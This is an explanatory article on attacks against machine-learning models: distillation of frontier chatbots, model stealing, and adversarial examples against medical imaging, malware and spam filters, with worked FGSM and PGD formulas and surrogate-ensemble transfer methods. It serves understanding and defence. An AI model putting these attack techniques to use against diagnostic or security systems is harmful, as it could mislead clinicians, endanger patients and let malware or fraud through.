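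On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They said DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million was misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way.

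The agencies listed the American models that each company had allegedly used, which makes their claims easier to check, but some of the details are wrong or odd. They say DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so later versions may have learned from these models, but the dates the agencies give can't be right. Oddly, the list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away. These problems don't refute the central allegation, but they are a reason not to rely on any single detail of it.

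China's government replied the next day through two ministries. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called the claims groundless and defended distillation as a common and neutral technique. It added that American companies had distilled many Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The comparison with American companies is limited because Chinese developers publish many of their models as open weights, often under licences that allow distillation, whereas Anthropic forbids distilling its models.

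DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report carried by ABC News. In *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, Stan (2026) noted that neither the foreign ministry nor, as far as was publicly known, the companies had rebutted the specific allegations. This leaves the American account of who collected the answers largely unchallenged, although the lack of a specific rebuttal is not an admission.

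### How much a copy retains

Kratsios conceded in the April memorandum that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", although they can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Someone who steals the weight file gets the original model's full performance.

Research partly supports the concession. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed at first, but closer tests showed that the copies reproduced ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. The copies improved little on tasks the collected answers did not cover.

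Distillation can work very well on a narrower skill. When DeepSeek published R1 in 2025, it also fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1. A model with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems from a US mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1, which has 671 billion weights. A version with 1.5 billion weights solved only 28.9%. DeepSeek had unrestricted use of R1 and its full reasoning, which an outsider copying Claude would not have. But the result makes it plausible that a few million well-chosen exchanges could considerably improve a model's coding or reasoning.

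It is harder to say how much of any Chinese model's ability came from American models' answers. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) notes that DeepSeek itself put its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier. That gap could reflect abilities that distillation fails to copy, or less computing power. Chinese developers also do their own research and training, so distilling American models does not necessarily keep them behind, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that they "can never get ahead of us" because they do it.

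An imperfect copy can still compete with the original if it is good enough and much cheaper. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers keep the gains they make from distilling each generation of American models. If so, a developer could repeatedly lose part of its lead even if no one steals its weights.

Anthropic's main security argument is that copies are unlikely to retain the original's safeguards. This is plausible, because millions of answers about programming would contain few refusals to help with weapons, so a model trained on them would probably not learn to refuse. However, the copy's developer can add its own safety training, and Anthropic presented no tests of the copies. Anthropic also warned that foreign developers could use distilled abilities in military and intelligence systems, but it gave no example of a system that uses them.

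### Copying a medical model

Keeping patient data confidential may not protect a medical model from being copied by a rival who has no scans. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) describes ADA-STEAL, an attack that copied the ability to write radiology reports from a model that handles both images and text. The attacker started with ordinary public photographs and needed no data resembling the model's training data.

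A radiology model will probably write some kind of report even when given a photograph of a dog, but a copy trained on thousands of dull, similar reports would learn very little. To make the reports more useful for training, ADA-STEAL enriches them with another language model and makes small, calculated changes to the photographs so that the target produces more varied medical text. The attacker then trains a new model on the pairs of images and reports. In tests on two medical datasets, this worked better than existing copying methods adapted to the same task.

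This is a laboratory demonstration. The copy did better than those made by other methods, but that does not make it safe to use on patients, because a report can read like a radiologist's and still miss a tumour. Bosch's AIShield, which sells protection for AI models, also helped to fund the research. The most plausible victim would be a company that sells radiology reports through an open online service, since a competitor could sign up as a customer. A model that accepts images only from a hospital's own scanners would be much harder to copy this way, because the attacker would first have to get thousands of altered photographs into the hospital's system.

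## Computing inputs that mislead a known medical model

Someone who has a medical model's original weights, not just a copy made from its answers, can calculate exactly how to change a scan so that the model gives the wrong diagnosis. An input deliberately changed to make a model err is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a doctor to see. Researchers have made adversarial examples from X-rays, CT scans, tissue slides and photographs of skin and eyes, but as far as is publicly known, only in the laboratory.

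### The one-step attack

An attacker can use the same arithmetic as training, but change the input and make the error larger:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here x is the original input, a list of numbers, and x′ is the altered version. L is the loss, the measure of error that developers use in training. It is small when the model confidently gives the right answer and large when it confidently gives a wrong one. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry for each number in x. The sign function replaces each entry with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker allows to any number in x.

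The formula follows from that limit. For small changes, the loss rises by about g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + g₃δ₃ and so on, where each g is an entry in the gradient and each δ (delta) is the change to the matching input. A product gδ is largest when δ has the same sign as g and is as big as the limit allows, so the attacker does best by moving every input by the full ε, even inputs that have little effect on the loss. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits this method to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who published it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method.

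The clinic's screening model gives the patient with measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) a score of 0.5, and the clinic correctly flags the patient. For a patient who needs the test, the usual loss is −ln p, where p is the model's probability. Its gradient with respect to the measurements is (p − 1) times the weights, or −0.38 × (2, −1, 0.5) = (−0.76, 0.38, −0.19). The signs are −1, +1 and −1, so shifting each measurement by ε = 0.2 in the direction of its sign gives (0.4, 0.6, 0.2). The score becomes 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.2, the probability falls from 0.62 to 0.45, and the clinic no longer flags the patient.

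A quicker method gives the same result. The attacker moves each input by 0.2 against the sign of its weight, so the score falls by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.7. To get a healthy patient flagged, an attacker would move each input the other way.

### Why images are easier to attack

A change of 0.2 is a fifth of each measurement's range, and a doctor who compared the altered numbers with the laboratory's report would notice. Images need far smaller changes because they contain so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and the weights have an average absolute value of 0.01. The attacker moves each number by 1/255, a single step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9, which is enough to turn a probability of 95% into one of 5%. The same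 change to each measurement would lower the screening model's score by only 0.014.

Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. Its effects are as often positive as negative, so they mostly cancel, and the typical shift is only about 0.015 if all the weights have the same magnitude. A model can therefore work well on a grainy scan and still fail on a clean-looking one that an attacker has altered. The attacker needs to know which way to change each pixel, and can work this out from the weights.

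The 5.9 is only an illustration, because a real network is more complicated than one weighted sum, but measured effects can be just as large. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites an earlier study in which changes of 0.004, about one brightness level, cut accuracy to 25.6% for CT scans, 23.9% for mammograms and 6.4% for MRI scans.

### Repeating the step

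In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ)))

The image after t steps is xₜ, and α (alpha) is the size of each step, usually smaller than ε. Π (capital pi) is the projection, which pulls any number that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

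With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.08, two steps take the example patient's first measurement from 0.6 to 0.44. A third step would take it to 0.36, which is more than ε from 0.6, so the projection returns it to 0.4. PGD ends at the same input as the one-step attack because the signs of the screening model's gradient never change. In a deep network, the signs change between steps, and the extra steps usually produce a stronger attack.

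### Three diagnostic tasks and a motive

Much of the later medical research builds on experiments that Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) described in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a public image-recognition network, for three tasks: finding diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. For the white-box attack they ran 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02, which is about five of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image if pixel values run from 0 to 1. For the black-box attack they calculated the changes on a separately trained model with the same architecture. They also tested patches, visible images that the attacker calculates once and can paste anywhere on any picture.

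| Accuracy on | Retinas | Chest X-rays | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from an ordinary image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under the white-box PGD attack, the models got every image wrong, whereas random guessing would get about half right. Their average confidence was 100%, so checking for low-confidence predictions would not catch the errors. Having the exact weights made the biggest difference for skin photographs. Patches cut from ordinary images caused far fewer errors than computed patches, which shows that most of the errors came from the computation and not just from covering part of the picture.

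Finlayson and colleagues also suggested that the likely attackers are people who already commit billing fraud. They cite an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. One Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond to such cases by paying for skin surgery only if a trusted model confirms the diagnosis. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter images so that the model always agreed. If the dermatologist altered only borderline cases, on which experts disagree anyway, a human reviewer would have little to object to.

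An insurer might also alter photographs of mildly diseased retinas to avoid paying for surgery, and a drug company might make tumours seem to shrink in a clinical trial. In 2019 Finlayson and his co-authors, including the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, presented the argument to a wider audience in the journal *Science*.

The record of fraud is good evidence of a motive, but the scenarios are hypothetical, and most assume that a model's answer decides a payment or a drug approval.

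### White-box tests in 2025 and 2026

In the most thorough recent test, *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked UNI2-h, a model for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Its weights are available on Hugging Face. UNI2-h turns an image of tissue into a list of features, and the researchers trained a small final layer that uses these features to classify the image as one of nine kinds of tissue. Together, the model and this layer classified 97.37% of unaltered images correctly.

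When the researchers calculated a separate change for each image, accuracy fell to 0%. The same changes hardly affected other images, where accuracy stayed at 95%, so an attacker would need the exact digital image in advance. The researchers then calculated one fixed pattern to add to every image. On images not used to calculate it, the pattern cut accuracy to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing. A one-step attack only cut accuracy to 67.2%, but it also used a different measure of error from the method that produced the fixed pattern.

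*Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that the pattern took about 13 minutes to calculate on one consumer graphics card. Random noise within the same limit had a negligible effect, as we would expect if its pushes cancel each other out. But the limit was fairly generous, at 20 brightness levels out of 255. The pattern was hard to see on the main set of images but clearly visible on a set of tumour images from another source.

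The fixed pattern is more worrying for a hospital than the fall to 0%, because an attacker could prepare it before the patient arrives and have malware add it to every image. The pattern works by scrambling the features, so the attacker needs only the public part of the model. A hospital that downloads UNI2-h would still be vulnerable even if it kept its own final layer secret.

Wang and colleagues also attacked SlideChat, which combines many small images into a view of a whole slide and answers questions about it. This time they calculated the pattern using the part of the system that processes the images. Accuracy across all the diagnostic tasks fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, but accuracy in identifying whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, which matters for treatment, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Results on small, isolated images may therefore exaggerate the effect on a complete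 diagnosis.

Models that answer written questions about medical images are also vulnerable. Pramana, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMed-R1*, fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on questions about eight types of image, including MRI scans and X-rays. It answered 95.43% correctly, but only 26.07% after PGD altered the images. Before fine-tuning, it scored 78% normally and 59.5% under attack. A small version of Google's MedGemma, which the researchers did not fine-tune, fell from 68.75% to 54.38%. Fine-tuning seems to have made Qwen3-VL-4B more accurate on unaltered images but more vulnerable to attack. The researchers do not state how large the changes to the test images were, so the figures are hard to compare with those from other studies.

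An attacker can also redraw the whole image. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) made new versions of chest X-rays with Stable Diffusion, using gradients from a diagnostic model to tune the text input that steers the image generator. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On a test covering many diseases, the attack lowered a DenseNet model's AUROC from 0.83 to 0.49, while PGD lowered it to 0.56.

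There are two reasons for caution about this result. A clinician read 95.9% of the redrawn images the same way as the originals when the task involved one disease, but only 73.8% when it involved many. The generator may therefore have changed the visible signs of disease in about a quarter of the many-disease images, and a model that changed its answer for those images was not necessarily wrong. The comparison with PGD is also doubtful. PGD lowered the AUROC of one single-disease model, a ResNet, only from 0.756 to 0.745. Finlayson and colleagues had reduced the AUROC of a model from the same family to zero, so Pal and colleagues probably ran PGD with weak settings. Their experiment shows that realistic redrawing can mislead a diagnostic model, but it is poor evidence that redrawing works better than a well-run gradient attack.

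### Between the scanner and the model

An attacker must also get the altered image to the model. A scan typically travels from the scanner across the hospital's network to an archive, and then to the software that analyses it. Pal and colleagues suggest, only as a theoretical possibility, that an attacker could alter the scan before it reaches the model by compromising the image-processing systems or changing data in transit. The attacker might be an employee with access to the archive, an intruder, a supplier who maintains the software, or the clinic itself, which could alter the image before sending it to an insurer.

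Some of these people could also have the weights. In federated training, several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' data, so each hospital's computers hold a full copy of the model. The study *Secure yet fragile* assumes an attacker who has taken over one of these computers, perhaps an imaging workstation. The attacker would have white-box access and a supply of real scans in the same place.

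In 2019 Yisroel Mirsky and colleagues showed that tampering with scans in transit is feasible. With a hospital's permission, they connected a small computer to its network and intercepted CT scans. They also showed that software could add tumours to scans, or remove them, convincingly enough to mislead radiologists in most cases. The altered scans also fooled diagnostic software, although the researchers made them without the weights of any diagnostic model. An attacker who wants to harm a particular patient would probably find this method more useful than an adversarial example, which a radiologist would still read correctly.

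A fraudster could more simply submit a scan from another patient who has the disease, which requires no weights or mathematics. Finlayson and colleagues argue that retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as individual as fingerprints. An insurer could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search past claims for images of the same body. Such checks would catch a swapped scan, but an adversarial example would pass because it is still a picture of the right patient.

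This answer holds only where insurers make such checks, because otherwise swapping the file is easier and works whatever model the insurer uses. A calculated attack is worth the trouble mainly when an outside organisation runs the model, verifies whose scan it is and pays according to the model's output, while the fraudster controls the image but not the model.

*LatAtk*, a study of attacks on the diseased areas of images, cites findings by Ma and colleagues that medical images need smaller changes than ordinary photographs to mislead a model, and that the altered versions are easy to detect. But detectors are much less reliable against an attacker who plans for them. Wang and colleagues found that slightly blurring tissue images removed most of the effect of their fixed pattern. When they recalculated the pattern to account for the blurring, the model's accuracy fell again. The blurring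 also destroyed fine detail that pathologists need.

None of these researchers reports an adversarial example that misled a model in the care of real patients, and no such incident is widely known. That is only moderately reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis and few hospitals would investigate it as anything else. But such attacks may well be rare, because fooling a model earns a fraudster very little where a doctor also reads the scan or the insurer doesn't rely on a model. That could change as models take over more decisions. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised a model that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's interpretation as early as 2018.

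### What adversarial training gains and costs

Adversarial training is a defence meant to work even when the attacker knows the weights. The developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer on the altered images. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ (theta) that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

where y is the correct answer for the input x, and δ is the attacker's change. Finding the maximum is the attack, usually by PGD, and the minimising is ordinary training.

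An attacker who can change each of the screening model's inputs by up to ε can always push its score the wrong way by ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Every input the model uses adds to that sum. Adversarial training therefore tends to shrink the weight of any input that helps the diagnosis less than it helps the attacker, and the model loses a little useful information each time.

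Medical images contain many faint patterns that models can learn from but people don't see, and small changes to an image can flip them, as Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They altered training images so that a model mistook each one for a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a specialist, the altered images would look like ordinary images with wrong labels. A second model trained on them still identified 59.24% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing, and it can only have learned to do this from the faint patterns.

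Ordinary models get part of their accuracy from these patterns, and lose nearly all of it when someone flips the patterns. Mouton and colleagues allowed changes of up to four brightness levels. Pramana and colleagues, whose results also appear here, used a different attack and did not report how large its changes were.

| Task | Standard model, unaltered images | Standard model, under attack | Adversarially trained, unaltered images | Adversarially trained, under attack |
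|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue types (Mouton and colleagues) | 88.55% | 0.04% or less | 76.08% | 57.45% |
| Retinal scans (Mouton and colleagues) | 82.90% | 0.04% or less | 72.60% | 59.00% |
| Questions about medical images (Pramana and colleagues) | 95.43% | 26.07% | 92.77% | 82.27% |

For the tissue task, the defence causes about 125 extra errors in every 1,000 images if all the tissue types are equally common. The hospital would see these errors in daily use, even if nobody ever attacked the model. Mouton and colleagues used images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the number of extra errors may be different at full resolution.

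Pramana and colleagues report a much better trade-off, with a loss of less than three points, but they tested their model only against PGD, the kind of attack it had trained on. Training also took 192 hours for each type of image instead of 144. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) reports no loss of performance. That model had the simpler job of finding faint objects in scans of a phantom, a test object that stands in for a patient, and one-step attacks had previously made it misclassify up to 75% of them.

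Results on everyday photographs suggest that adversarial training normally reduces accuracy substantially. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 30 adversarially trained models with standard models of the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The adversarially trained models were 8.52 percentage points less accurate on average, and got only 46.69% right when attacks changed the images by up to four brightness levels. Bunzel also found that researchers rarely report how accurate a comparable standard model would have been, which hides the loss of accuracy from anyone deciding whether to use the defence.

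Training on altered images may also fail to protect a model against new kinds of attack. When Pal and colleagues used altered images for three quarters of the training, AUROC under their redrawing attack rose from 0.44 to 0.54, still far below the 0.80 the model had achieved on unaltered images.

Finlayson and colleagues called the choice an ethical one, because protecting a model against attacks that may never happen makes it less accurate, so it misses more real disease. Losing ten points of accuracy would be hard to justify for a model that reads scans from a hospital's own machines and has its results checked by a radiologist. An insurer that pays claims automatically has more reason to accept the lower accuracy.

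Adversarial training can help even without an attacker. Mouton and colleagues also tested their models on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and other common faults. The standard model for retinal scans classified 27.72% of these images correctly, while the adversarially trained one classified 60.90% correctly. The researchers added the faults artificially, and training a standard model on similar faults might have closed some of the gap. But a clinic that receives poor images from many different machines might prefer the adversarially trained model even if it expects no attacks.

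## Using a copy to defeat a system that stays closed

Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't rule out attacks that rely on gradients. An attacker can calculate a misleading input on a surrogate model and then send it to the real system, hoping it will fool that system too. The surrogate might be a copy trained on the target's answers, a public version of the same model, or an unrelated model that anyone can download.

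### Why models share mistakes

Two models trained on similar data tend to learn and rely on similar patterns, including some too faint for people to see. An input that reverses these patterns will therefore often mislead both models, even though their weights differ.

Suppose an attacker wants the clinic's screening model to miss the patient with the measurements (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), whose score is 0.5. The attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.18. If the attacker knows the real weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, they can lower the score by 0.18 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.63, to −0.13, and the clinic no longer flags the patient.

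Suppose the attacker has only a surrogate, trained on another hospital's patients, with weights of 1.8, −0.9 and −0.2. Its third weight has the wrong sign, so the attacker moves the third measurement the wrong way. The real score falls by only 0.18 × (2 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.45, to 0.05, and the clinic still flags the patient. A second surrogate has weights of 2.1, −1.2 and 0.7. Averaging the two surrogates gives weights of 1.95, −1.05 and 0.25, which all have the right signs, so an attack built on the average works as well as one built on the real weights. Averaging helps because it partly cancels out each surrogate's quirks but keeps the patterns they share, which the target probably uses too.

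With images, a surrogate can be wrong about many pixels and still be useful. In the simple image model with 150,528 inputs, moving every input in the right direction cut the probability from 95% to 5%. If all the weights are the same size, a surrogate that gives the right direction for 80% of the inputs keeps 60% of the effect, because the wrong moves cancel an equal number of right ones. The probability still falls to about 35%. If three surrogates each give the right direction for about 80% of the inputs and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right for about 90%, and the probability falls to about 15%. Real surrogates often share errors, so the gain is usually smaller.

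In *SoK*, a survey of how attackers can help one another, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) report that attacks transfer better from a surrogate to its target when the attacker's data overlaps with the target's training data, or at least resembles it, and when the two models behave alike and have similar architectures. But Zingg and colleagues note that attacks on language models sometimes transfer even between unrelated models, so publishing one model's weights can make other models less safe.

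Researchers usually measure transfer as the share of altered inputs that also fool the target. That figure is hard to interpret without the size of the changes, the target's error rate on unaltered inputs and the success rate of an attack that uses the target's own weights. It also depends on whether the attacker needs one particular wrong answer or just any error, which is easier to cause.

### Gmail's file sorter

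Most of these comparisons come from *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Gmail. Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify each file's type and send it to the right specialised scanner. Google had published Magika's weights, and the study found that Gmail was running the same ones, which gave outsiders white-box access to one part of a closed system.

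If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF as another kind of file, the file never reaches the PDF scanner. Changing 13 bytes, about as much data as 13 letters of text, made Magika misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats, and the altered files still worked. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, also got a malicious PDF through Gmail to a second account of their own, with Google's permission. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and they had to get it past simpler checks as well. This controlled demonstration on a live service doesn't show that most malware could get through this way.

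The obvious defence is to retrain the model and keep the new weights secret. When the researchers tried this, an attack built on one surrogate with the same architecture succeeded 35% of the time with ten bytes changed, compared with 90% for an attack that used the target's weights. Adding more surrogates brought the success rate close to that of the attack using the target's weights. Many attackers would struggle to match the researchers' training data, which was similar to Google's and came from a collection of 20 million files. Giving the secret model a different architecture made transfer harder but didn't prevent it.

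Google then developed a stronger defence and installed it in Gmail. Even a well-resourced attacker now has to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, and they don't regard the defence as a complete solution.

### A medical attack built on four public models

MedFocusLeak, an attack published in April 2026, does not need a surrogate that closely resembles its target. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,000 medical images, including X-rays, CT scans, mammograms and photographs of skin. Their surrogates were four public, non-medical versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions.

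The attack leaves the part of the image a doctor would examine unchanged. It alters patches of the background by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels, so that the surrogates associate them with a different diagnosis. It is also designed to shift the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of the image) from the disease to the altered patches. In one example, a model's report on a brain scan changed from a possible tumour to a completely normal result.

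The researchers sent the altered images to six models that write about medical images. They used three scores:

| Score | How the researchers calculate it |
|---|---|
| Misdirection (MTR) | A language model, GPT-4, compares the reports on the original and altered images and gives a mark from 0 to 1. A plausible change to an important detail scores high. An unchanged diagnosis, or a switch from an X-ray to an MRI scan, scores low |
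| Image similarity (AvgSim) | A medical version of CLIP compares the two images, with 1 for a perfect match |
| Combined (MAS) | The first two scores together, so that an attack does well only if it changes the report and leaves the image looking similar |

A misdirection score of 0.48 is an average of marks given by a language model. It measures how much the reports changed, not whether either report was correct, so it doesn't mean that 48% of the diagnoses were wrong. The combined score is harder to interpret because the paper defines it as a geometric mean (the square root of the product), but the main results match a plain product. The misdirection scores are the safest to compare.

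| Target | Type | Misdirection score |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | Open-weight, general | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Open-weight, general | 0.75 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | Open-weight, medical | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | Closed, general | About 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, general | About 0.48 |
| MedVLM-R1 | Open-weight, medical | About 0.40 |

The approximate figures come from dividing the combined score by the image similarity. The two closed models resisted the attack better than most of the open ones, but this is poor evidence that secrecy protected them. The attack never used any target's weights, so all six models were effectively closed to it, and the most resistant was an open-weight model. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason step by step resist the attack better. They may be right, but the six models also differ in size, training data and how they process images,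 so the comparison can't show whether the reasoning training made the difference.

The researchers also removed one surrogate at a time, which gives better evidence about transfer. The scores for the full attack vary slightly between experiments.

| Surrogates used | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | MedVLM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Without OpenAI's large CLIP | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
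| Without OpenAI's base CLIP, 16-pixel patches | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Without OpenAI's base CLIP, 32-pixel patches | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Without the CLIP from LAION, a non-profit group | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Every surrogate helped, but the choice of surrogates mattered as much as their number. Without LAION's model, the attack on Gemini almost completely failed. The near-zero scores are also some evidence that GPT-4's marks didn't simply reflect ordinary variation between two reports on the same scan.

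Other results are less convincing. The researchers say the attack nearly doubled the best rival's combined score on GPT-5, from 0.225 to 0.408, but their table lists one rival at 0.330. They also label some of the ultrasound results, including those for GPT-5, as "predicted", so it is unclear whether they measured them. The changes to the images were also somewhat visible. Three medical interns rated the altered images' quality at an average of 3.5 out of 5, where 5 means indistinguishable from the original and 3 means noticeably altered but still readable.

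MedFocusLeak is a laboratory demonstration, although it was tested on two commercial models that newer versions have since replaced. The results make it plausible that someone who can get an altered scan into a hospital's system could mislead the hospital's closed model without stealing or copying it.

### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Some companies' products also give away enough information for outsiders to build a surrogate or find a weakness. Proofpoint's software, which filters business email, wrote spam scores into message headers, the technical details that most readers never see. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, security researchers Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that trained a copycat model on a collection of these scores. They could then study the copy to learn what earned an email a good score.

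NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's public catalogue of security flaws, states that attackers could use these insights to write malicious emails that get better scores. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), listed in a database of AI flaws, reports that the researchers did get past the live system.

Proofpoint accepted that every version of its Email Protection product was affected, but rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. The company explained in its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) that the copied score was an intermediate one that the product did not use directly to block spam. The engine that produced it looked only for spam, while other tools looked for malware. Proofpoint also updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers had a second engine that adjusted its scores for each recipient. The company advised customers to stop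 their systems from returning scored messages to outsiders, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

Much of Proofpoint's reply is persuasive, because a copy goes out of date when the target changes and the copied model was only one part of the filter. But the reply doesn't show that the attack failed, and an email that gets past a spam filter can still lead someone to hand over a password. Researchers carried out the attack as a demonstration, and neither the catalogue entry nor the reply mentions criminals using it.

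### Cylance's favourite game

Cylance, a security company owned by BlackBerry, sold a malware detector that relied heavily on machine learning. In July 2019 researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian firm, reported a general weakness in it. They had studied the software on their own computers, where they could examine its workings and see the scores it gave to programs.

The detector was strongly biased in favour of one video game, probably because Cylance had tried to stop it blocking the game by mistake. The researchers added harmless text from the game to malicious programs. This did not change what the programs did, but the detector usually rated them as safe. The method worked on all ten of the most common malicious programs they tried and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

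The researchers did not need a surrogate or a gradient. They studied one installed copy and found a flaw that affected other customers too, because they all ran much the same model. BlackBerry Cylance confirmed the flaw and released a fix within days, but disputed that it was a universal bypass. The company said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances.

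### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos being uploaded to its iCloud storage service against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a model that converts a picture into a code of 96 ones and zeros. The code should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses the picture, and unrelated pictures should have different codes.

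Apple had already included a version of NeuralHash in its operating systems. Within two weeks of the announcement, a developer had extracted it and published a way to run it elsewhere. Others soon produced pairs of unrelated pictures with the same code. An attacker with the weights can use gradients to adjust a harmless picture until its code matches another picture's. The danger was that someone could send innocent people pictures that would trigger false matches, or overwhelm Apple's reviewers with false matches.

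Apple replied that the extracted model was a generic version, not the one it planned to use. Apple would act only after about 30 matches on one account. A second model, kept secret on its servers, would then check the matches, and human reviewers would check them after that. Apple had also encrypted the list of codes, so an attacker would first have needed to learn a code on the list.

These measures would have made a false accusation unlikely. But the secret second model would have helped only if false matches built on the first model, or on some other surrogate, rarely transferred to it, which nobody outside Apple could test. Apple dropped the plan in December 2022 after widespread privacy objections. It had never used the system on customers' photographs, so the false matches have been demonstrated only in the laboratory.

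### Whether real attackers need gradients

Many people who defend commercial systems doubt that criminals use such methods. At a seminar in 2022, some participants from industry summed up their experience as "Real attackers guess". This prompted Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a group from universities and companies including Meta and the antivirus maker Norton, to search a public database of AI incidents for evidence. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they report that they found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

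Researchers also examined data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing samples. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Those in a small sample of the rest used simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

In a 2021 contest, participants tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit its solution, and the winners were the last. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, but a criminal may care more about time.

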